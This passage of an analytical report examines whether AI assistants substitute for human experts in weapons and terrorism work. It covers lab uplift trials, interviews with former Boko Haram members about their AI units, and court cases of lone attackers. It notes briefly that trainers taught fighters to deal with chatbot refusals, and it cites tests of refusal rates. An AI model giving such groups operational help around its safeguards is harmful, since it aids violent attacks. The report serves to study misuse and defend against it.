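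All of this testing was done on paper. Anthropic emphasizes that there is a large gap between even a perfect plan and carrying it out, which is hard for experts too. In a companion trial, ten biologists used the model for more open-ended planning, and graders found that it elaborated on unworkable ideas without challenging them. Anthropic concluded that the model could not yet distinguish workable approaches from unworkable ones well enough to replace an expert. Judging whether something will work is the fourth of the master mechanic's jobs, and the others depend on it when nobody is there to check.

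### Specialists against generalists

Two later exercises compared specialists with trained people from outside the speciality. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic describes six biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using AI. Each pair had 16 hours to devise a way of protecting a crop against a hypothetical disease. Three were plant disease specialists, including two of the world's leading experts on the disease, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility.

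Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, with two specialist and three generalist teams. It reports that the specialists did slightly better this time, but the graders could not reliably tell specialists' work from generalists'. The specialists' remaining advantage was that they noticed small technical problems the model had not mentioned and could steer it elsewhere.

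This is the closest any published trial comes to showing an assistant replace a specialist. It suggests that specialist knowledge is losing much of its value for planning among people who already have a doctorate in a neighbouring field. The evidence is thin because there were only eleven teams over two exercises. No team worked without AI, so nobody can calculate how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. However, seven of the nine people who answered for the September exercise said they could not have completed it without the model.

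Every biologist worked with a dedicated AI user, so a generalist team had two experts, a trained scientist and someone skilled with AI. The exercises may show a group replacing a scarce specialist with two people who are easier to find, in which case the expert's role moves to them instead of disappearing.

Other results from the same cards suggest that the models complement expertise. In the Mythos 5 tests, seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. The model helped the non-specialists, but Anthropic found that it helped more when its users had more expertise. With Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught its errors more often, while the others tended to carry them forward. The weaker Kenyan business owners had the same trouble, doing worse than the stronger ones with similar advice.

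Such ratings vary a lot from person to person. On a five-point scale of usefulness, two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as equal to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it zero. With so few raters, one person's opinion can change the conclusion.

### Whom the trials should test

Critics of the Active Site trial argue that it tested the wrong people. They say that as models get better at biology, they will first help people who already know what to ask and can spot a bad answer, and only later help novices. A trial with novices would then reveal the danger long after it had arrived. The critics add that known attackers were seldom novices. Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists, and American investigators blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on a senior biodefence researcher.

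The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) similarly suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. Experts in neighbouring fields may also use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

The best argument for testing novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose one person in a million would kill on a huge scale if able to. That would be 300 of 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 of the 200,000 with biology doctorates. For the doctorate holders to be the greater danger, each would have to be more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice. That is plausible if the task has many steps. If a strong actor has a 90 percent chance of completing each step and a weak one has 50 percent, the invented figures used to illustrate Sandberg and Nelson's model, the strong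 actor's advantage exceeds that ratio at 13 steps. Which group is more dangerous therefore depends on how long and hard the task is, and on how many steps an assistant can take care of.

The count also treats attackers as random members of the public, but a clandestine organization can choose which of its members to train, and Aum deliberately used its scientists. For organizations, people with part of the necessary training are probably the most important group to study, but the trials have studied them least. Beginners matter more for small or isolated groups that have no partly trained member. Evidence about beginners also bears more directly on replacement, because it shows what happens when no expert is present.

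The Active Site data offer a limited check on the claim that prior knowledge makes AI more useful. Hong and colleagues found no sign that participants with more biology experience gained more from AI in the cell-growing task. But all the participants were near-novices, so the range of experience was narrow.

Studies focus on novices largely for practical reasons. METR, which ran the software developer trials and had a researcher on the Active Site team, points out in a post on the lessons of the Active Site trial (METR, 2026) that experts are harder to recruit, that success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure, and that the work needs more oversight because some of it could be misused. Experts may also differ from one another far more than beginners do, which makes it hard to form comparable groups. One remedy is to have each expert do two matched tasks,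 one with AI and one without, and compare the two results.

AI companies' safety rules reflect the same division. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, make and use known kinds of weapons. It reaches the higher threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that currently limits the development of new kinds.

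The lower threshold concerns roughly the kind of people Active Site recruited. Anthropic finds it hard to say with confidence whether its recent models cross it, and applies the corresponding safeguards as though they do. A model reaches the higher threshold when it can, in effect, fully replace a specialist. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had not reached it, partly because the model makes mistakes that take considerable expertise to catch. In June it had said that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and might already replace world-class experts in a few areas.

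### Volunteers working alone

New models come out faster than controlled trials can test them. METR counted four leading models released during Active Site's eight-week trial, and the results appeared six months after the trial ended. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR recommends running large trials about every six months to check whether quicker tests of the models still predict what people can do with them.

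Some newer tests have no human participants. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out as much of a laboratory workflow as it could by itself, in simulation and with harmless organisms. A simulation cannot show what would happen with real equipment. But if automated laboratories take over more of the handling, trials of novices' manual skill will measure a barrier that matters less.

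Unlike a clandestine group, the Active Site volunteers had a complete laboratory, all the materials, legal permission and as many attempts as they wanted. They did not have to find suppliers, set up equipment or hide anything. RAND's historians thought that a safe place to experiment was one of the things that distinguished groups that learn well, and every participant started with one. In these respects the trial understates how hard the work would be underground.

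In other respects the trial makes the work look harder. Participants had 156 hours, could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and received hourly pay with a bonus for completing the study, a weaker motive than a committed member would have. Most importantly, each participant worked alone, while an organization can divide the work and give each part to whoever is good at it. If a person has a 16 percent chance at a task and five people try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 58 percent. Members of a real group would share some of the same mistakes, so the true figure would be lower, but a trial of individuals still understates what several people can do. No published trial has compared whole teams of beginners at the bench with and without AI.

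The same gap exists for trained people. As of May 2026, a literature search had found no laboratory trial that compared experienced people working with and without an assistant, and the trials that Anthropic described in June and September were planning exercises. Active Site has mentioned that later trials could test doctoral students.

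## Interviews with former members: AI use inside Boko Haram

The most detailed evidence on how a whole organization uses chat assistants comes from former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement that has fought the Nigerian state since 2009. Antonia Juelich, of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, interviewed 27 of them over 57 sessions in north-east Nigeria. The resulting report, *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, was published on 10 July 2026. Its title comes from a former commander's remark.

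Juelich interviewed former members of Boko Haram's two rival factions, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with the Islamic State, and Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS). According to ADF Magazine, the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, so many of them had held positions that gave them access to AI tools.

Boko Haram is much larger than most clandestine organizations. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that the conflict has killed about 43,000 people and displaced 3.1 million. The factions have camps where members can train and experiment, which RAND's historians thought helped groups learn. A cell hiding in a city could not copy everything that Juelich's interviewees describe.

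Published accounts give different dates for the interviews. Small Wars Journal dates them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, and France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) puts the latest in mid-2025. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026.

Juelich most likely interviewed people in 2025 and 2026 about AI use between 2023 and mid-2025, so the earlier dates probably refer to the events rather than the interviews. In a podcast from the national security publication Lawfare, *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026), Juelich said that the interviews "cover" 2023, 2024 and the first part of 2025. Two newspaper reports from July 2026, including *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026), say that the interviews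 took place "over the past year", which fits the Washington Examiner's dates.

Most of the accounts concern 2024 or earlier. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reports that only one interviewee could speak about 2025. Most of the AI systems described were therefore older than those Active Site's volunteers used in the summer of 2025.

### Foreign trainers and AI units

Former members said foreign operatives, some with links to the Islamic State, introduced AI to ISWAP by training selected commanders during repeated visits between 2023 and 2025. About 30 to 50 leaders and chosen fighters from across the faction's territory attended one session, HSToday reports. The trainers projected a chatbot onto a big screen, and one former commander told Juelich that this was where OpenAI's logo first became familiar.

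The trainers also brought laptops, set up accounts, taught commanders how to prompt the systems, and later gave more help online. The Islamic State paid for subscriptions. Former members of JAS described similar training from different jihadist contacts. Juelich suggests that other Islamic State affiliates have probably had the same training, because the Islamic State shares technical skills across its provinces. The interviewees all came from Nigerian groups, so this is an inference from how the network usually works.

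Both factions then set up AI units, which former commanders told Juelich had five to 20 people. According to The New Humanitarian's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI*, the factions staffed them with trusted people from senior operational and technical posts, including bombmakers, gun specialists and engineers. The units asked the AI systems questions, turned the answers into advice for the chain of command, trained other commanders and managed the accounts.

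Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools. A fighter with a problem took it to a commander, who either had access or passed it to the AI unit, and the answer came back the same way. Juelich told Byman and colleagues that only mid-ranking commanders and above may use AI. The factions have similar rules for phones and the internet because they rely heavily on coercion and do not trust their foot soldiers.

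The interviewees named six assistants: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They described asking about:

- unfamiliar weapons captured from the army, and how to maintain and repair them
- the design of explosive devices
- tactics, such as how many fighters to send and how to respond to new measures by the army
- logistics, vehicles and staying secure
- drones
- attacks that had gone badly, and what to change next time

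One former member said the group asked AI whenever it did not clearly understand something. Most of these questions are routine for an armed group, and a farmer or mechanic might ask harmless versions of many of them.

### Which of the expert's jobs moved

AI assistants have most clearly taken over from outside experts in supplying information, and questions about captured weapons are the best example. Juelich explained that members who seized an unfamiliar weapon used to contact people in their network, then wait for an online reply from the Islamic State or a visit from a trainer. Now they take the weapon back to camp, and a commander asks an assistant about it. The interviewees described the old advice as slow but did not say it was worse, so much of the gain may be in time saved.

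The assistant also seems to have taken over some of the diagnosis of failures. Interviewees described using it to troubleshoot weapons and review failed attacks. Juelich told AFP, in a report carried by eNCA, that being able to ask specific questions was new compared with the internet. These accounts offer more than the older record, in which RAND's historians found almost nothing about how groups work out why something failed.

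But the access rule probably makes diagnosis harder. The fighter who saw what went wrong is usually not the person typing the question. Details can be lost as the account passes through a commander to an AI unit, and the assistant cannot question the fighter. PIRA had a similar gap between the members who fired its mortars and the engineers who designed them.

Members still had to practise in person, which remained dangerous. After failing to get past the trenches around Nigerian bases, ISWAP fighters asked an AI assistant how to jump them on motorcycles, and kept asking questions as they practised. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that eighteen of them died in training and eight learnt to make the jump.

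In one of the study's most quoted lines, a commander said, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." Yet members used AI for the motorcycle jump and still learned by deadly trial and error. Without the AI's advice, more fighters might have died, or the group might have given up after the first few deaths. Boko Haram also loses many members in other kinds of training, according to *Five Things*, from the biosecurity newsletter mattsbiodefense (2026), so its leaders may accept losses that most groups could not.

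Members also relied mostly on their own judgement. Interviewees had noticed that assistants give false answers, and one told Juelich that they "still have to supplement with our brain". They compared answers from different systems to see which was most useful. Some described deaths during experiments with explosives after members had apparently followed an assistant's instructions. Juelich could not establish whether the instructions were wrong or the members had carried them out badly. Researchers had the same difficulty explaining why so many of Active Site's volunteers failed, even though, unlike Juelich, they could read the conversations.

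No interviewee is reported to have described an AI assistant vouching for anyone. If anything, the leaders now also have to decide whom to trust with AI. The foreign trainers may also have vouched for the tools. Some jihadist supporters online had argued that AI was un-Islamic, and commanders probably found it easier to accept from the Islamic State's own people. Their trust in the trainers would resemble the trust that kept Collins's physicists working on a measurement they had never seen succeed.

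### New intermediaries, or the old ones with a new tool

According to these accounts, Boko Haram's factions came to depend less on outside experts for some questions and more on intermediaries who teach AI use or operate the AI. Juelich argues that knowledge about AI now spreads between armed groups by the same routes as weapons skills and battlefield tactics. The interviewees saw their main limitation as a shortage of people with technical expertise and skill in using AI, and believed they could have got far more from the same systems.

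The New Humanitarian describes the AI units as staffed by bombmakers, gun specialists and engineers, who were already the group's experts. This suggests that the factions mostly gave their existing specialists a faster way to find answers, rather than replacing them with a new class of expert.

Garicano's formula shows why this could matter. In the repair firm example, every mechanic had an assistant, so half as many questions reached the master and the master added fewer repairs. Boko Haram's fighters have no assistant, so they send as many questions up the hierarchy as before, but each may take less time to answer.

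Suppose only the master mechanic has the assistant, and it cuts the time per question from a tenth of a day to a twentieth. The mechanics still solve 80 percent of problems themselves, so the master can now serve 1 ÷ (0.05 × 0.2) = 100 mechanics instead of 50. Those 100 complete 80 repairs a day alone and 95 with the master's help. The master therefore adds 15 repairs a day instead of 7.5, whereas giving everyone the assistant made the master less valuable.

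This reasoning holds only if the group has enough unanswered questions to fill the specialist's spare time, which seems likely in a war. The specialist must also use the assistant better than another trusted member would, which nobody has tested for Boko Haram. The factions may have chosen specialists because their knowledge helps them spot bad answers, as in the trials with trained biologists, or because the leaders already trusted them.

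The rule limiting who can use AI looks more like a way to control fighters than a sign that the work is difficult. The factions restrict phones in the same way, and using a phone takes no special skill. If only trained people could get useful answers, the AI units would be as scarce as the experts they support, and losing them would hurt as much. But a faction that lost its AI unit could let more members ask questions.

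Members need training partly because AI companies' systems refuse many of the requests that interest an armed group. The trainers taught members to deal with these refusals. To the extent that refusals stop untrained people, trained members are more valuable. A group without foreign patrons to train its members would then get less from the same assistant, which is one way AI might favour organizations that are already well connected.

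### Does the capability outlast its members?

HSToday's summary of the study concludes that AI has become part of how the factions operate, supported by people, devices, payments and access rules, and that this makes the capability more durable than any single member's knowledge.

There are good reasons to expect an AI assistant to make a group somewhat less dependent on individual experts. Anyone with the account can look up published facts, so the group doesn't lose them when the person who knew them dies, although it can still forget what it worked out for itself. Each unit also has several members, who train others. Suppose a unit has five people and each has a one-in-five chance of being killed, captured or defecting within a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all five that year is about one in 3,000.

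But the losses may not be independent. People who share a few laptops probably work near each other, and a single raid could take the whole unit and its equipment. If the chance of such a raid is one in ten per year, the unit is hundreds of times more likely to disappear than in the first calculation. A raid would also give the army any records the unit had kept of its questions, much as captured ledgers have exposed other groups.

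Boko Haram's use of AI also depends on outsiders. AI companies can close accounts, and both factions relied on foreign contacts for training. Interviewees described suspensions as an inconvenience, but they were talking about a period when the companies were less alert to this kind of use. The group also needs an internet connection that does not reveal its location. Tricia Bacon, a political scientist who has studied al-Shabaab in Somalia, told Byman and colleagues that American air strikes have made that group limit its use of phones and the internet, and that this is likely to affect its use of AI.

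The interviews cannot show whether a faction's AI capability is durable, because former members can describe the faction only up to the day they left. Someone would have to observe an AI unit after it lost its best people or its accounts and see whether the work continued. Some of Juelich's interviewees were technical specialists whose own departures were small tests of this kind, but they were not there to see the result. It is plausible that the capability would survive such losses, more so for facts than for skills.

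### How much weight the accounts can bear

Juelich's method has several strengths. Almost everything researchers previously knew about jihadists and AI came from what supporters posted online, which was mostly propaganda. Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade and, France 24 reports, had to build a lot of trust before people would talk. They gave about two interviews each on average, which gave Juelich some opportunity to follow up on earlier answers. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, said the accounts supported what Klein's own research had begun to uncover.

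Dexter Ingram, former head of the US State Department's Office of Countering Violent Extremism, points out in *The Handler Was the App* that the study rests on former members' testimony, not server logs, and offers no proof that the fighters became measurably more lethal. People who have left an armed group may play down their own part, say what seems to interest the interviewer, or be mistaken. The software developers in METR's trial overestimated how much AI had helped them, even though they were describing work they had just finished.

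Fighters who died after following the assistant's bad advice could not be interviewed, so the sample probably makes the assistant look more helpful than it was. Members who never had access to it are also likely to be under-represented.

AI companies hold logs that could resolve some of this. In The New York Times' *How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle*, a Google spokesman said that the company's technical experts had reviewed the work and found the responses "neither specific nor detailed enough to result in misuse". This is the only published attempt to check what an assistant told the group, and Google has an interest in the answer.

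Google and the interviewees could both be right. A general answer that is useless to a beginner might remind experienced bombmakers of something or help them choose between two ideas. In that case the assistant complements expertise, and a test of whether its answers enable novices would miss the effect.

The study does not measure uplift, and no one compared AI advice with what members could have learnt from army manuals or a visiting trainer. HSToday notes that the study does not claim AI enabled any attack that would otherwise have been impossible. ASIS International quotes a stronger claim from the report, that several AI improvements together enabled complex operations that no single improvement could have. The two statements are compatible because the second compares several improvements with one, not AI with no AI.

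It is hard to tell how much AI contributed to ISWAP's work on armed drones. Juelich's interviewees said that the group had experimented for a long time, searched the internet and had foreign help before AI gave members the specific answers they needed. People tend to credit the last thing they tried before something worked. The earlier experiments may have taught members enough to ask a good question, and the foreign help may have mattered just as much.

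Juelich acknowledges most of these problems. Some interviewees said that AI had reduced casualties in their own ranks, and Juelich told Byman and colleagues that such gains are very hard to quantify. When a group becomes more powerful, many other things have usually changed too. Juelich also stresses that the group's use of AI remains conventional. Some former members were open to mass-casualty weapons, but leaders who had discussed biological weapons apparently thought these were out of reach.

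### Safeguards then and now

The interviewees called the restrictions on AI systems manageable, and Juelich found that safeguards did not appear to prevent misuse throughout 2024. According to the report that mattsbiodefense quotes, it "is not known" whether newer safeguards would do better. AI companies have responded that their protections have improved since 2024.

OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that its policies prohibit terrorist activity and that it designs its systems to refuse requests about building weapons or facilitating violence. It said it can disable accounts, block related ones and work with the police. Anthropic said it builds its safeguards to refuse requests tied to violence, attack planning and explosives, and uses automated checks and a threat intelligence team. It added that no single company can counter these threats alone.

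In their replies, both companies described what they intend their systems to do. In the portions the Washington Examiner reported, neither disputed the interviews or said whether it had found the factions' accounts.

Evidence on recent models is mixed. In July 2026, the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism published tests of 27 leading models on about 2,500 prompts based on real terrorism cases. The models refused outright 57 percent of the time overall and about 80 percent of the time when the prompt concerned explosives. Ingram notes that the tests used single requests in English only and covered 26 of the 151 kinds of use that Tech Against Terrorism has identified. A trained team that keeps asking would probably get further. The tests do not show how useful the answers would have been to Boko Haram.

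Juelich wants companies to test their systems against organized groups that share what they learn, as well as against isolated users. Juelich also argues for minimum standards across the industry, because strong safeguards at one company achieve little if another company's are weak. Uneven safeguards may also favor organized groups, since an AI unit has the time and the people to look for the weakest system, while an isolated person may try one assistant and stop at a refusal.

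### Routine help for groups that already function

Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that Juelich's report reinforced her own research, in which terrorist groups used AI more for practical tasks, such as surveillance, choosing targets and basic guidance on bombs, than for futuristic weapons. She calls this "operational assistance". None of it is technically sophisticated, but she thinks it can remove obstacles that have traditionally complicated terrorist operations. Juelich calls it the "operational middle ground" and thinks governments have paid too little attention to it.

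Hersman also regards the interviews as only part of the evidence. AI companies may notice suspicious accounts, intelligence agencies may have classified reports, and researchers may talk to former members, but nobody combines this information. Hersman has proposed a centre where officials and company representatives could do so. The centre would best help to show whether AI can replace experts by matching an interviewee's account of a problem with the log of what the assistant answered.

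Bacon thinks the change so far is mostly incremental, with improvements of perhaps 5 or 10 percent in some activities and at most about 20 percent. These figures are impressions rather than measurements. CSIS similarly expects AI's effects on terrorism to be cumulative rather than revolutionary. Juelich agrees that most gains so far are in efficiency but worries that they add up, and that a group could eventually solve a technical problem it couldn't solve before.

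Boko Haram may also be unusual. Juelich's report describes it as one of the most adaptable armed groups, and its ties to the Islamic State gave it trainers that other groups lack. Bacon says al-Shabaab lags behind the Nigerian groups in adopting AI. Besides facing air strikes, al-Shabaab is busy spreading drone skills that some members learnt from the Houthis in Yemen, and Bacon thinks any organization struggles to adopt two new technologies at once.

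Bacon is more uncertain about groups that form now and build their routines around AI from the start. Both of Boko Haram's factions were fighting before chat assistants existed and had experienced people to put in their AI units. A new group might have an assistant before it has a bombmaker or engineer, and nobody has yet interviewed former members of such a group.

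## Court records and incident counts: attackers with little or no organization

Lone attackers and small cells often have an assistant but no bombmaker or engineer to lose. Losing experts can hurt an organization badly. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, a paper for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Broekaert and Clarke report that the Islamic State's vehicle bombs became less deadly towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers were dying. Someone who never had an engineer benefits from an assistant only if it adds something to a search engine and their own efforts.

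Attackers with little or no organization account for much of the terrorism in rich countries. According to Europol's *EU TE-SAT 2026* (2026), lone actors or small cells were behind most of the attacks and plots in the European Union in 2025. Nobody has run an experiment on such attackers, so the evidence comes from police, prosecutors and researchers who collect cases.

### Counting cases

In *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, Broekaert and Webber (2025) use their own database of that year's plots and attacks in which someone used AI for operational planning. They describe a notable rise in such cases and identify three roles for AI: helping people learn, producing images of a planned attack, and refining plans through conversation. Learning and conversation overlap with the master mechanic's first two jobs, information and diagnosis, but producing images does not correspond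 to anything an expert teaches.

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) counts more than 30 public cases, as of 1 July 2026, in which AI acted as an "operational assistant". The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. They include violent extremism and mass violence as well as terrorism. AI played some part in the attacks that caused these deaths, but the victims might have been killed without it.

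These numbers are small compared with the total. Tech Against Terrorism's cases come from around the world, while Europol counted 45 terrorist attacks and 486 terrorism arrests in 2025 in the EU alone. The EU figures also show no wave of attacks in the year Broekaert and Webber saw AI use surge. Attacks fell from 58 in 2024 to 45 in 2025, while arrests rose from 449 to 486, according to ASIS International. A one-year change of that size could have many causes, so it is only weak evidence that AI made little difference.

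We would expect the count of AI-assisted plots to grow even if assistants were useless to attackers, because more people use them. Suppose there are 100 plots a year, and the share in which plotters use a chat assistant for anything at all rises from 10 to 40 percent. The number of AI-assisted plots rises from 10 to 40, even though the plots are no more numerous or dangerous than before.

The true number of cases is probably higher than the published number. Broekaert and Clarke point out that many foiled plots never become public and that researchers rarely see the full details of an investigation. In *Guardrails Under Test*, Adam Hadley, the director of Tech Against Terrorism, calls prosecutions a "lagging indicator" because they reflect conduct from months or years earlier and include only cases that led to a charge. Known cases also come mostly from rich countries. DW's *Could AI help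 al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) names the United States, Canada, Israel, Finland, France and Austria. Police in these countries have the staff and equipment to search a suspect's devices, and reporters there will publish what the police find.

Lists of cases can also overstate what AI did. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) summarizes a list that includes the man accused of starting a deadly fire in California in January 2025, and says he used ChatGPT "to plan the arson". DW reports that he had ChatGPT make pictures of cities on fire and asked it who would be legally liable if a dropped cigarette started a blaze. The images and the question might help a prosecutor show his state of mind, but neither would teach anyone how to start a fire.

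Official statistics could fix some of these problems. *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) describes a proposed American law, the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, that would require annual assessments for six years. Agencies with access to whole case files could report how many suspects used AI and how many did not, which outside researchers cannot do.

### What the assistant did in four cases

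On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a crossbow, at Windsor Castle. A British court later convicted him of treason. He had discussed a plan to kill Queen Elizabeth with Sarai, a chatbot that played the part of his girlfriend. According to the Algemeiner, Chail asked whether the plan was possible even if the Queen was at Windsor, and the chatbot replied that it was, which gave him encouragement but no expertise.

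In April 2025, police in Vienna arrested an 18-year-old Islamic State supporter on suspicion of planning to attack the Israeli embassy and a Shia mosque. Broekaert and Clarke report that investigators found no imminent plot, but did find ChatGPT logs containing fantasies about violence and questions about explosives. Public reports do not explain whether or how the teenager got past the model's safeguards, so it is unclear if the answers contained anything useful. The chats clearly affected the investigation, but there is no sign that they made the teenager more capable.

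In May 2025, a 16-year-old stabbed classmates at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. DW reports that the attacker had written a manifesto with ChatGPT's help. That is the only help ChatGPT is known to have given, and the attack required no technical skill.

The case that comes closest to an AI assistant teaching an attacker is from India. In May 2026 the country's National Investigation Agency filed charges over a bomb that exploded in Delhi in November 2025. According to CSIS, the charge sheet reportedly accuses the principal suspect of using YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to build a rocket-type weapon. CSIS does not say whether that research contributed to the bomb that exploded. The charge sheet also does not separate ChatGPT's contribution from YouTube's, and Active Site's novices rated YouTube above any AI model. Investigators also linked the suspect to al-Qaeda's branch in the Indian subcontinent,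 which may have given him human teachers too.

None of the four cases shows an assistant doing a specialist's work, partly because most attackers do not need a specialist. CSIS says that guns and several common types of bomb accounted for more than 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the past decade, and using a knife or a vehicle takes even less skill. An assistant cannot replace an expert in an attack where an expert would have added nothing, so court records about simple attacks are a poor test of how well assistants teach difficult skills.

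### Encouragement and skill

The number of successful attacks depends on how many people try and how often they succeed. Technical advice mostly affects how often they succeed, while encouragement of the kind Chail got mostly affects how many try. If encouragement led 10 percent more people to attempt an attack without changing attackers' skills, there would be about 10 percent more successful attacks, and tests of skill would not detect the increase.

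Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that AI had not replaced virtual planners, the Islamic State members who coached attackers online. But he said lone attackers had to some extent turned to chatbots for the support planners used to give. Broekaert and Clarke expect more of that role to shift to chatbots, and think it almost certain that more Islamic State sympathizers will seek personalized advice from chatbots unconnected to the group.

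The researchers DW interviewed do not expect this to cause many more successful attacks. Dass expects more attacks to involve AI, but does not think that AI will make them succeed or that there will be many more attacks overall. Emily Klein of Moonshot, which works against online extremism, said there wasn't necessarily evidence that AI was causing more people to become terrorists, but she thinks it might speed up a person's path to violence by validating existing grievances. Hadley is more worried, telling DW that it is one thing to find a bomb-making manual and "quite another to have a bomb-making coach".

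Court records are unlikely to settle whether AI makes plotters more competent, because they mostly cover people who got caught. Suppose 100 plotters use a chat assistant and 100 equally competent plotters do not. Police stop 40 of the non-users but 60 of the AI users, because some of their chats come to light. A researcher who sees that 40 AI users and 60 non-users carried out attacks might conclude that AI makes plotters less competent. The bias can also work the other way. If police search every attacker's phone but not the phones of people they dismiss as harmless, they will find AI use mostly among successful attackers.

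### The sceptical case

A May 2026 article in *CTC Sentinel* gives the fullest argument that the danger is overstated. It relies on the psychologist James Gibson's idea of an affordance, which is what something allows a person or animal to do. A tree can provide food, a hiding place from predators or a view over the landscape, depending on who needs it. A technology's value to terrorists similarly depends on their circumstances, and they often find uses that its designers did not intend.

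Two earlier frameworks list 19 qualities that make a technology attractive to terrorists, such as being cheap, simple, reliable and easy to obtain. The sceptics group these into capability, availability and effect, and acknowledge that nobody has tested either framework. They argue that AI does well on availability but less well on the other two. In planning and research, it makes better use of information that people could already find. They found no evidence of a workable path from a chatbot's answer to a previously unknown attack method.

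AI also makes propaganda cheaper to produce, but it does so for everyone, including governments, and people pay attention to only a little of what they see. The sceptics describe radicalization as a messy process that depends on human relationships, and they think AI may help it along but seldom causes it.

They also warn of false affordances, which are things a tool appears to offer but does not. A fluent wrong answer from an assistant is one example. A trained person may notice the mistake, but a lone beginner probably won't and has nobody to ask. The biologists in Anthropic's trials had this problem in a safer setting.

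The sceptics' last argument is that spending money and attention on an imagined threat leaves less for a real one. Politicians warned of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction before the invasion of Iraq, and later of devastating cyberattacks. Researchers have yet to confidently attribute any destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organization, and meanwhile attackers were using knives and vehicles.

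Wells (2025) supported parts of this view in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, which called terrorists' adoption of AI relatively slow and found that they mainly used it to improve what they already did. But the lack of evidence means little if few researchers have looked for it. The sceptics themselves cite a review of 28 studies on AI and terrorism, only one of which considered, in passing, how better access to information might benefit terrorists.

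Hadley replied to the article in *Guardrails Under Test*. He agrees with nearly all of its reasoning but thinks it supports the opposite conclusion, because some freely available AI models are themselves cheap, accessible and easy to adapt. He also thinks the sceptics are wrong to look for one decisive piece of information. Over a long conversation, an assistant might correct a user's misunderstanding, remove a doubt and make the user feel that another party takes the project seriously. This is plausible, and the Chail case gives it some support, but Hadley does not measure how much such conversations matter.

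In Tech Against Terrorism's tests of 27 models, about a third of the answers gave more usable help than a web search would easily turn up. This is evidence against the claim that assistants only repeat what a search engine finds. But the tests didn't measure what people could do with the answers, and in the Active Site trial much of the help never turned into finished work.

### Where analysts expect the most change

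CSIS accepts much of the sceptical argument but thinks that people who focus on spectacular attacks overlook how terrorist movements survive. It expects AI to matter most in propaganda, recruitment, fundraising, disinformation and the routine work of running an organization. For example, a movement that once needed translators and a media team can now address audiences in many languages cheaply. CSIS also notes that many groups need money more urgently than exotic weapons, and expects AI to make their fraud and fake charity appeals more convincing.

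In this work AI replaces translators, designers and fundraisers, who are easier to find than a bombmaker. It might still strengthen a group considerably, but the group would depend on its technical specialists as much as before. The chatbot mentors that CSIS worries about matter more for lone attackers, because they have no organization to maintain. These mentors matter particularly in the United States, where CSIS often sees radicalized individuals and small cells as the most persistent threat.

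Broekaert and Clarke reach a similar view from the history of the Islamic State. They describe a cycle in which a group's first attempts at using a technology are clumsy, repeated attempts improve them, effective use rises sharply, and governments then respond. The Islamic State's supporters usually experiment with a technology before its official media approve it. If AI follows this pattern, the clumsy use seen so far is weak evidence about later use.

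They found little evidence that AI propaganda has brought the Islamic State larger audiences or more recruits. In the online discussions they examined, supporters talked about using AI in attacks more often than they showed they could do it. Broekaert and Clarke conclude that AI makes the worst outcomes more severe but only moderately worsens more likely ones, such as better propaganda and planning. They add that small gains in efficiency can add up.

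### What survives the interviews from Nigeria

The *CTC Sentinel* article appeared about two months before Antonia Juelich's interviews with former members of Boko Haram. In a note, it cites the terrorism researcher Thomas Hegghammer's observation that jihadists did not appear to be using generative AI, because they had no operational need for it. The interviews contradict this, at least for Nigeria, where both Boko Haram factions had been using AI to plan attacks and repair weapons well before the article came out. According to HSToday, Juelich said the field had "significantly underestimated" terrorists' adoption of AI.

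The article's claim about availability also needs revising. It cites low internet access in countries such as Chad, where only 13 percent of people were online in 2025, as a limit on terrorists' use of AI. But Boko Haram's factions gave AI to a few trusted members, who need only a few laptops and a connection. National averages matter more for lone attackers, who have to get online themselves.

The sceptics expected religious groups to be wary of AI, and this seems partly right. In June 2025 a magazine published by the Islamic State's Afghan branch told readers that using AI was a personal religious duty. The magazine soon withdrew that description, a change some researchers attribute to mockery from other jihadists, but kept the rest of its advice. Doubts about AI's legitimacy may therefore slow its adoption by such groups without stopping it.

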